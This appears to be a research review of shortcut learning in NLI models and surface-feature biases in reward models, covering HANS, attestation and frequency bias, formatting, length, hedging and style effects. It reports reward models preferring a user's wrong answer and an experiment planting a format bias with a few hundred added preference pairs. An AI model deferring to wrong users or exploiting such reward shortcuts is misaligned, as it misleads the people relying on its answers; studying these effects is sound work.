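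| GPT-3, 16 examples | 77.6% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 73.7% |

GPT-3 scored slightly below RoBERTa-large on the challenge set, HANS. Si and colleagues emphasised the gap between the ordinary test, MNLI, and HANS, which was 2.3 points for GPT-3 and 12.0 for RoBERTa-large. GPT-3's gap was smaller mainly because it did worse on MNLI.

GPT-3's 73.7% on PAWS looks much better, but always answering *not a paraphrase* would score 72% if these were the same pairs that Tu and colleagues used. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 could distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases, although it clearly didn't share the encoders' strong lean towards *paraphrase*.

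Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested later models on each HANS heuristic separately. The table gives accuracy on non-entailment pairs, first with an instruction alone and then with three random MNLI examples added to the prompt:

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% → 99.3% | 73.5% → 71.3% | 80.0% → 92.0% |
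| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% → 92.9% | 48.6% → 37.0% | 47.2% → 30.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8% → 38.7% | 58.3% → 23.3% | 40.2% → 9.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.7% → 3.6% | 53.8% → 3.1% | 34.9% → 1.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.0% → 75.3% | 46.4% → 59.5% | 25.4% → 33.1% |

GPT-4 got nearly all of the lexical overlap pairs right, but it still got about a quarter of the subsequence pairs wrong. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B did much worse when given the examples. Three examples are too few to show that overlap usually goes with entailment, so they probably just made these models more likely to answer *entailment*. GPT-3.5 also became more accurate on true entailments, which fits this explanation.

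Asking a model to reason step by step before answering often helped, but not always. It raised Llama 2 70B's score on lexical overlap from 40.7% to 69.7%, but lowered GPT-4's score on subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%. The written reasoning could also contain the shortcut. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers," Gemini-Pro wrote that "The professor recommended the bankers" restates the same idea, and answered *entailment*.

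Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger Llama 2 models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step. This trend is clear when the prompt contains examples, but with the instruction alone, the 13B model did worst and the 70B model did at least as well as the 7B one.

Gururangan and colleagues found that crowdworkers often used negation when writing contradictions, and this cue affected GPT-4 too. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct label. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered *contradiction* more often. Some of the drop must be due to the odd wording, because repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red," also lowered accuracy to 67.4%.

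### Shortcuts in the prompt

A prompt can also create a shortcut that exists nowhere else. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labelled reviews and added a word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of those with one label. They then added the same text to test reviews with the opposite label. In another task, where the model had to find a film director's name, they put a marker around the directors in the examples and around an actor in the test sentence. The table shows how many points of accuracy Meta's OPT models lost:

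| OPT model | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, sentence | Director names, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| 2.7B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| 6.7B | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| 13B | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

Adding the text only to the prompt or only to the test reviews made little difference, so the models were using the link between the text and the label. One marked example out of eight was enough to cause a large drop.

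Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. Their results on film reviews mostly support this, but on product reviews with the added sentence and on director names, the largest OPT model's performance dropped less than that of the smaller ones. They did not test NLI because models of that time did poorly on it from prompts alone.

These results are compatible with those of Si and colleagues, whose prompts contained ordinary examples. In Tang's prompts, the added text predicted the label perfectly. A person would ignore the sentence "This is a shortcut.", but nothing in the examples shows that the label doesn't depend on it. A model that learns better from prompts may also be better at learning the wrong rule from them.

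Another experiment by Si and colleagues helps separate what a prompt teaches from what a model already has. They gave GPT-3 passages with questions about social groups. When a passage didn't answer the question, the correct response was "unknown." With eight balanced examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 96.8% of these unanswerable questions right. When all eight examples gave a stereotyped answer to an unanswerable question, its accuracy on them fell to 2.6%.

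When the eight example answers went against the stereotype, accuracy was just as low (2.5%), and GPT-3's guesses still favoured the stereotype almost as strongly. The prompt had led GPT-3 to stop answering "unknown," but its bias toward the stereotype probably came from its training. Adding an instruction to treat groups equally and choose "unknown" when information was missing raised accuracy with the stereotyped examples from 2.6% to 96.6%, but cut accuracy on the answerable questions from 97.3% to 51.5%.

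### Judging a hypothesis from memory

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a bias in NLI that can arise without any NLI training data. A model with this *attestation bias* tends to judge that a premise entails a hypothesis because it has seen the hypothesis stated as fact, regardless of the premise.

They started from pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" / "George Bush is a politician from Texas," which is an entailment. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one that takes the same types of names:

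- Premise: "George Bush resided in Texas."
- Hypothesis: "George Bush is a politician from Texas."

The hypothesis is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise, because many people live in Texas without going into politics. When McKenna and colleagues inspected the altered pairs, about 10% happened to be entailments, but *entailment* was the wrong answer for nearly all the others.

Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered *true*. For GPT-3.5, the ratio of wrong *entailment* answers was

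$$\frac{P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{attested})}{P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{not attested})} = \frac{41.3\%}{18.8\%} \approx 2.2$$

The ratio was 1.9 for Meta's LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for Google's PaLM-540B. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped, with rates of 39.0% and 17.6%.

Names seem to trigger a model's memory. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice," and the entailment holds for any other place and food. But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X," the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 75.7%. With other real names, it fell further, to 66.5% for rare names and 55.3% for common ones.

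The effect on overall performance was large. The next table uses the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It divides the original pairs by whether a model would get them right by going on memory alone. The last two columns do the same for *frequency bias*, a tendency to answer *entailment* when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise:

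| Model | Memory gives the right answer | Memory gives the wrong answer | Frequency gives the right answer | Frequency gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

On an older NLI dataset with more varied sentences, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4 when what the models remembered was misleading, but GPT-3.5's fell from 84.6 to 47.5.

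The evidence that pretraining causes attestation bias is fairly strong. LLaMA and PaLM had no instruction tuning, so instruction data can't explain their results. The prompt can't easily explain them either, because whether a hypothesis was true didn't predict the answer in its four worked examples. Two had a true hypothesis about Google and YouTube, and two had a hypothesis about an unknown "John." In each pair, one hypothesis followed from its premise and the other didn't.

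Attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only artifacts in SNLI, since both let a model predict the label without using the premise. But attestation bias comes from what the model memorized in pretraining, and rewriting an NLI dataset wouldn't remove those memories. The bias could also matter in practice. For example, McKenna and colleagues describe a model that is meant to answer questions from a company's rulebook but instead answers from what it read in pretraining.

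In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) work around this bias by having a model rewrite the premise into several statements it takes to be true, then combining its answers for each. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) still found the bias in Llama 3, Mistral and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it, but fine-tuning on counterfactual data, in which valid inferences involve facts that aren't true, reduced it more.

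### A bias with two sources

Frequency bias often gives the right answer, because general terms tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol," and "contains" is the more common expression. The reverse inference fails, and frequency bias gets this right too, because "consists chiefly of" is less common.

McKenna and colleagues also tested this bias with random premises, replacing names with placeholders so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer *entailment* when the hypothesis had the more common expression. This bias also appears in models that had only pretraining.

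But fine-tuning can strengthen it. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, fine-tuned four models on the same kind of counterfactual data that had reduced attestation bias. They then tested them on pairs where frequency gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. The scores are areas under the curve:

| Model | Before, frequency right | Before, frequency wrong | After, frequency right | After, frequency wrong |
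|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Nearly all the improvement was on pairs where frequency gives the right answer, because the fine-tuning data, built to remove one inherited bias, contained an artifact that reinforced another, the frequency bias. In the entailments, the verbs in the hypotheses were on average almost six times as common as those in the premises, while in the non-entailments they were less than a third as common. In MNLI, the corresponding differences are only about 5%.

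Before fine-tuning, the larger Llama scored higher than the 8B model on both kinds of pair, but the gap between the two kinds was no smaller. Pairs that go against frequency may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap isn't a pure measure of the bias.

### Several biases in one item

More recent models handle individual cues better, so *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* combines them. The researchers first looked for cues that affect GPT-5.1, using MNLI samples with equal numbers of each label. For example, GPT-5.1 answered *entailment* for 43% of pairs with high word overlap, instead of the expected 33%.

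They chose five cues that all push towards *entailment*: high word overlap, high similarity in meaning, a hypothesis much shorter than the premise, a speculative word such as "might," and a man in a male-dominated occupation. In one item with all five cues, the premise describes a plumber called Morgan who makes furniture from recycled wood to brighten up the home and save money. The hypothesis is "He might build furniture to decorate the home and save costs."

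This one really is an entailment, but two thirds of the items are not. One set of 6,000 items has all five cues in each item, and another has a random three of the five. In the table, the numbers in brackets put accuracy on a common scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, because chance is 50% on HANS but 33% on the other tests:

| Model, instruction only | MNLI | HANS | Three biases | Five biases |
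|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% (79) | 76.2% (52) | 68.6% (53) | 53.2% (30) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% (74) | 73.7% (47) | 71.8% (58) | 46.7% (20) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% (59) | 65.5% (31) | 49.6% (24) | 34.2% (1) |

Raw accuracy falls steadily from HANS to three biases to five. After adjusting for chance, the two larger models do no worse with three biases than on HANS. Accuracy still falls from three biases to five, where Llama 3.1 8B is almost at chance.

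Larger models generally did better, but the gains were modest relative to the extra computing power. Among Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the average probability of *entailment* on the five-bias set fell only slightly as model size increased.

The researchers also tried four debiasing methods that don't change the model's weights. One of them, batch calibration, averages a model's label scores over many items and corrects for any label it favours overall. On the five-bias set, the best method for each model added 1.6 points for Qwen3, 5.5 for Gemma and 7.7 for Llama. If the cues pushed every item equally towards *entailment*, batch calibration should have removed most of the problem. But it added less than a point for Qwen3 and Gemma, so those models were probably failing to tell the items apart.

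Putting three MNLI examples in the prompt, one for each label, raised Gemma's score from 46.7% to 59.6%, more than any debiasing method did. Yuan's three random examples often made models worse, so the balance of labels may matter.

Reasoning before answering had very different effects on the two sets:

| Model | Three biases, direct answer | Three biases, reasoning | Five biases, direct answer | Five biases, reasoning |
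|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The low scores on the five-bias set may partly reflect its labels. Its neutral items pair a premise about someone with a unisex name, such as Alex the constable, with a hypothesis that begins with "He." They are labeled *neutral* because Alex could be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean Alex and answer *entailment*. A model that answered *entailment* on all of these items and got everything else right would score 67%, not far above Claude's 63.4%. The labels can't fully explain the low scores, because the models also made many more errors on contradictions than on entailments.

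A separate test shows more clearly that stereotypes affect GPT-5.1. It used pairs such as a premise about a nanny and a hypothesis that calls the same person "the man," again with equal numbers of each label. GPT-5.1 answered *entailment* 59% of the time and *contradiction* 35% for male-dominated occupations, compared with 36% and 58% for female-dominated ones. Pretraining is a likely source because ordinary text often associates occupations with gender, but this experiment can't rule out instruction data.

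### What is known about current models

No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on HANS, or for attestation or frequency bias. The bias-ensemble results for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 are the closest. HANS is still used, but often on much older models, such as the BERT-base model that Ravuru and Srivastava tested in 2026.

Newer models have been tested on ordinary NLI. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) includes 315 Hebrew NLI pairs. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the reference labels on 73.7% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 79.9%, compared with 82.9% and 89.1% for two human annotators. GPT-5.4-mini matched 95% of the entailment labels but only 46% of the contradictions. This could reflect a bias towards predicting *entailment*, but the test doesn't control for word overlap or memorization, and one of the annotators matched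 only 63% of the contradictions.

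## Do reward models on stronger backbones rely less on surface features?

Reward models on stronger backbones rely less on some surface features, but not all. When one developer trained reward models on the same data with different backbones, the larger models were less likely to prefer a user's wrong answer or a wrong answer with attractive formatting. But they still gave hedged answers much lower scores, and they were about as sensitive as small models to the writing styles of particular language models. Preference data often made more difference than the backbone, so many comparisons between reward models are hard to interpret.

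### Surface features in preference data

Preference data contain regularities similar to the link between word overlap and entailment in MNLI:

| Feature | Why it often goes with the preferred answer | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer answers often cover more | The short answer is right and the long one wrong |
| Lists and bold text | They make an answer easier to read | The formatted answer has worse content |
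| Confident tone | Correct answers are often direct | The hedged answer is right |
| Agreement with the user | Users are often right | The user suggests a wrong answer |
| Style of the model that wrote the answer | Better models win more comparisons | The weaker model gives the better answer |

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted some of these features in four preference datasets. One contains about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones. GPT-4's judgments for the AlpacaEval benchmark were more lopsided, with bold text in 43% of preferred answers and 17% of rejected ones.

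Unlike word overlap, some of these features have value in themselves. People may want a list instead of a block of text, so a preference for lists isn't always an error. The clearest tests therefore put the feature in the incorrect response and check whether it changes the ranking.

Training data can change these preferences while the backbone stays the same. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models built on DeBERTa, a 435-million-parameter encoder. The second was trained on the first one's data plus Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Eloquence added 1.40 points to the first model's reward and 0.81 to the second's, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The second model still ranked 26% of Anthropic's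 pairs against the human choice, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made the disagreement worse.

### Five reward models, two controlled comparisons

Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested come from the main series in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose models were all trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. These three use Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B as backbones. The fourth model, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also uses Llama 3.1 8B but has different training data. The fifth is an older DeBERTa model.

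Comparing the two Qwen models isolates the effect of backbone size fairly well. The two Llama models share a backbone, so the differences between them show how much results can vary for other reasons. DeBERTa differs from the other models in size, architecture and data, so its results can't show which of these matters. The table gives the results before any correction. The position figures are averages over four question sets.

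| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | Skywork-Qwen 8B | Skywork-Llama 8B | AllenAI-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the user's wrong answer | 63% | 43% | 24% | 31% | 58% |
| Preferred the user's right answer | 60% | 84% | 96% | 89% | 99.6% |
| Spread in accuracy across answer positions (points) | 22.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
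| Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Change in accuracy when the right answer is verbose (points) | +34.2 | −11.8 | −13.9 | −7.5 | −25.0 |
| Average sensitivity to model style | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

### Agreement with the user and answer position

For the agreement test, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right option highest. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is 12," and scored the options again. Skywork-Qwen 8B switched its highest score to the user's answer much less often than the 0.6B version did on all four question sets, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

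DeBERTa went along with the user about 60% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Part of this may come from the test, because a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right by luck, and the filter then treats those questions as ones the model could answer. Lucky guesses could also inflate the result for the 0.6B model, though probably less.

The two Llama models differ by more than 27 points, compared with 19 points for the two Qwen models, so the rest of the training made at least as much difference here as a 13-fold increase in backbone size. AllenAI's model seems to defer to users in general. When given a correct suggestion on mathematics questions it had got wrong, it changed to the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for Skywork-Llama.

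A reward model scores one answer at a time, so position here means where the right option appears in the question's list of choices. Fein and colleagues put the right option in each position from A to D and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, which ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points across models and question sets. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first over the last. The larger Qwen model had a smaller standard deviation than the 0.6B version on three of the four question sets, and on the fourth both were at 2 points or less.

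### Hedging and confidence

The hedging test puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and compares it with a wrong answer stated directly. Hedging lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama, which scored highest of the five on a general reward-model benchmark, picked the hedged correct answer only about 46% of the time.

DeBERTa lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it was already close to chance. A better comparison uses the same wrong answer with and without the hedge. A model should prefer the hedged version, which is less misleading. Averaged over the four question sets, DeBERTa preferred the hedged version 34% of the time, compared with 26% for AllenAI's model, 13% for Skywork-Qwen 8B, and 5% for both Skywork-Qwen 0.6B and Skywork-Llama. The larger Qwen model did a little better than the smaller one,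 but the Llama model, trained on the same data, did no better than the smaller Qwen.

Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low," "medium" or "high" to answers, and correlated the level that earned the highest reward with whether the model had ranked the right answer first. The stronger backbones clearly did better, with correlations of 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen 0.6B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen 8B and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama. Skywork-Llama's rewards therefore contain some information about when it is likely to be right, yet it penalises a hedge almost every time. This may be because the preference data contain few cases in which a hedged answer deserved to win, but the experiment doesn't test that.

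### Length

To test how answer length affects reward models, Fein and colleagues had a language model solve grade-school math problems. For each problem, they selected a correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had the language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. DeBERTa preferred the short correct answer to the incorrect one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, but preferred the long correct answer 83.7% of the time. All four newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Skywork-Qwen 8B, for example, fell from 84.9% to 71.0%.

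Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that the developers had curated to remove a preference for length. The sizes of the penalties fit this explanation, since they are nearly the same for the two Qwen models, which share their data, but very different for the two Llama models, which don't. Padding arguably makes an answer worse, but a padded right answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

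The reversal also depends on the test, and the same reward model can penalise length in one setting and favour it in another. When the models scored 64 answers to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts, which are mostly open-ended requests, four of the five tended to give slightly higher rewards to longer answers to the same prompt (correlations between 0.07 and 0.17). Only AllenAI's model had a negative correlation (−0.06).

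### Sensitivity to a model's writing style

Fein and colleagues measured style by how likely a response is under a given language model, compared with other models. For a response *y* to prompt *x*, they calculated

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m = s_m - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p$$

Here *P*<sub>m</sub> is the probability under model *m*, and the median is over the nine other models in a panel of ten. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into different units. If *s* is −0.40 for Qwen2.5 7B and the median for the others is −0.50, then Δ*s* is +0.10, and the response is more typical of Qwen2.5 7B than of the rest. The final measure is the rank correlation between Δ*s* and the reward across 4,800 responses that 24 models gave to real user requests.

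Averaged over the ten language models, the size of this correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model, including DeBERTa. Correlations for some individual language models were larger. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. DeBERTa also gave higher rewards to text typical of Llama 2, while Skywork-Llama gave it lower ones.

A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to only about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, and 0.37 to about 14%. Some of the correlation could reflect quality, since Qwen2.5 7B is one of the better models in the panel and text that resembles its output may be better. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much weaker model from the same family, had a negative or near-zero correlation with all five rewards, which fits this explanation. Stronger backbones didn't reduce the correlation, but these results don't show how much of it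 is an error.

### Formatting against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favor style over content. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat illustrating quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement," which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

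The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy is measured on pairs where the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" on pairs where the styles match, and "hard" on pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

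In the table, the first row comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from *Skywork-Reward-V2*:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Skywork series, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 38.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
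| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 33.3 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 24.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 33.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% | 23.7 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |

Within the V2 series, a larger backbone improved hard accuracy a lot and easy accuracy only slightly. This looks much like the HANS results, where stronger encoders gained most on the examples that contradict the shortcut.

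The gap between easy and hard comparisons can shrink because the model gives style less weight or because it judges content better. Comparing odds helps separate these causes. The odds of a correct ranking were 7.7 times as high on easy comparisons as on hard ones for Qwen3 0.6B, 4.8 times as high for Qwen3 8B, and 5.0 times as high for Llama 3.1 8B. So style had somewhat less influence on the two larger models, but Llama 3.1 8B's lead over Qwen3 8B seems to come entirely from better judgment of content. This calculation is rough because it pools four very different kinds of prompt.

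Across developers, model size poorly predicts accuracy on hard comparisons. The 70B model did no better on them than the Skywork V2 model with a 0.6B backbone. Hard accuracy rose by 40 points from the first Skywork series to V2 with the same 8B Llama backbone, compared with 15 points from the 0.6B to the 8B Qwen model. An experimental version of the Llama model, trained on extra pairs whose labels the developers had reversed, reached 93.5%.

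High accuracy on the hard comparisons isn't always a sign of good judgment either. Liu and colleagues found that one model, SOLAR 10.7B, scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones. It appears to have the opposite bias, towards plain answers.

### A few hundred pairs can create a format bias

Reward models with the same backbone can have opposite preferences about formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed features such as bold text or emojis from answers and had preference models choose between the original and edited versions. Four models built on Llama 3 8B chose the version with emojis in 15%, 28%, 55% and 70.5% of cases, where a neutral model would be near 50%. All four preferred bold text, in 77.5% to 98% of cases.

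Zhang and colleagues then created such biases on purpose. They started from about 72,000 preference pairs, deleted every example with bold text or lists, and added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected one didn't. The reward model again used Llama 3 8B:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
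| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs at most. In MNLI, strong encoders learned to rely less on word overlap from a similarly small share of counterexamples. A backbone that learns quickly from rare examples can evidently pick up a new shortcut just as easily when the data contains no counterexamples, and the clean dataset had none because it contained no formatted answers. However, Zhang and colleagues used only one backbone, so their results don't show whether a weaker one would be easier or harder to bias.

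The reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, even though its training data contained no bold text. This may reflect an inherited bias, but the rate is only about two standard errors above 50%.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for preference pairs that a reward model gets right only after training on them. They trained 25 versions of a reward model with a Llama 3.2 1B backbone, leaving out about a fifth of the users each time. The memorisation score of a pair is

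$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If the versions trained on a pair give the chosen answer an average probability of 0.9, and the versions not trained on it give an average of 0.3, the score is 0.6.

In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, one of the best predictors of this score was which model wrote each answer. The reward models had learned to favour the styles of models that people usually preferred. They misjudged new pairs in which people had instead chosen the other model's answer, and they had to memorise such pairs in their training data.

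Similarly, the reward models favoured longer answers on new pairs, and in many of the PRISM pairs with high memorisation scores, people had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The models also favoured answers that complied with a request and had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. As with the counterexamples in MNLI, memorising these pairs lowers the training loss but leaves the shortcut in place for new pairs.

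In a second dataset, Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the answers, so the reward models could not use the writer's identity as a shortcut. They did much worse on new pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues treat the effect as an artifact of how the dataset's creators found participants. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics. But these users may have had different preferences, in which case the reward models failed to generalise across people rather than relying on a shortcut.

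A smaller experiment with a 3B backbone gave the same pattern. The 3B model memorised slightly more and was only slightly better on new pairs. This is evidence against quick improvement with size, but both models are small. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three epochs, although one epoch gave the best validation results, so their reward models probably memorised more than is typical.

### Changes of wording

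Benchmarks for reward models can have artifacts too. In the mathematics part of the widely used RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer." A rule that looked only for the box would score 100%. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, and accuracy dropped from above 95% to as low as 73%.

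Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better, including paraphrases, typos and irrelevant text such as "and true is true," which comes from an earlier stress test for NLI. Ten leading reward models, from 3B to 70B parameters, all lost accuracy, and the larger ones were not clearly more robust. The classifier with the highest original score lost its lead on 18 of the 28 changes. In a separate experiment, a reward model they trained in the ordinary way fell from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning questions.

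The ten models had different training data, so this comparison could easily miss a benefit from size. A model that fails on misspelled text also hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) offers a closer comparison within two model families, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, which process both images and text. The models scored recorded attempts at a task, and researchers reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. Larger models in the same family tended to be more sensitive to the wording.

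### Generative reward models and AI judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* lists RM-Bench results for some reward models that write out a judgment instead of returning a score from a separate layer. One of them, J1, averaged 73.4% with an 8B Llama backbone and 82.7% with a 70B one. The type of backbone also mattered. RM-R1 reached 79.1% with an ordinary 32B Qwen model and 83.9% with a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These scores are averages over all nine style comparisons, so the gains could reflect less reliance on style, better judgment of content, or both.

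Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges by giving them an instruction, without training them on preference pairs for the task. Older judges had strong format biases. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of Zhang's pairs and the version with emojis in 87%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, had almost disappeared from five judges released in 2026, and that these judges showed no bias towards opinions presented as popular. But all five still had a verbosity bias when asked which answer was better.

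*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, including several recent ones. Its researchers warn against generalising from this because they used one set of instructions and one measure of length. The study also found that newer OpenAI models agreed more with the reference answers on difficult comparisons. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Better pretraining may be one reason, but these models also differ in their later training, most of which OpenAI hasn't published.

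## What do reward models inherit from the language model they are built on?

Reward models inherit at least some value preferences from the language models they are built on. In the best-documented case, reward models built on Llama rank words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma do, and words about relationships lower. The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. Researchers have also found political leanings, dialect effects and higher scores for common words in reward models, but most of that evidence doesn't show whether these come from the underlying language model or from the preference data.

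A reward model may inherit preferences from instruction tuning as well as from pretraining, because developers usually build it on a language model that they have already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Separating the two sources requires testing the language model before and after instruction tuning.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. They used a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-token response to the "greatest thing ever" question from the opening section, then sorted the tokens by score. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, so searching all two-token responses would require billions of scores.

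The two reward models that put "Love" and "Freedom" first also differed at the bottom of their rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to violent words and slurs. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring items were mostly fragments of computer code, though "homosexuals" was also near the bottom. The 2025 paper attributes the first pattern to training for harmlessness and the second to training for helpfulness. But both models had the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. The data more plausibly explain why both models gave low scores to some minority groups, because preference datasets may mention these groups mostly in rejected responses.

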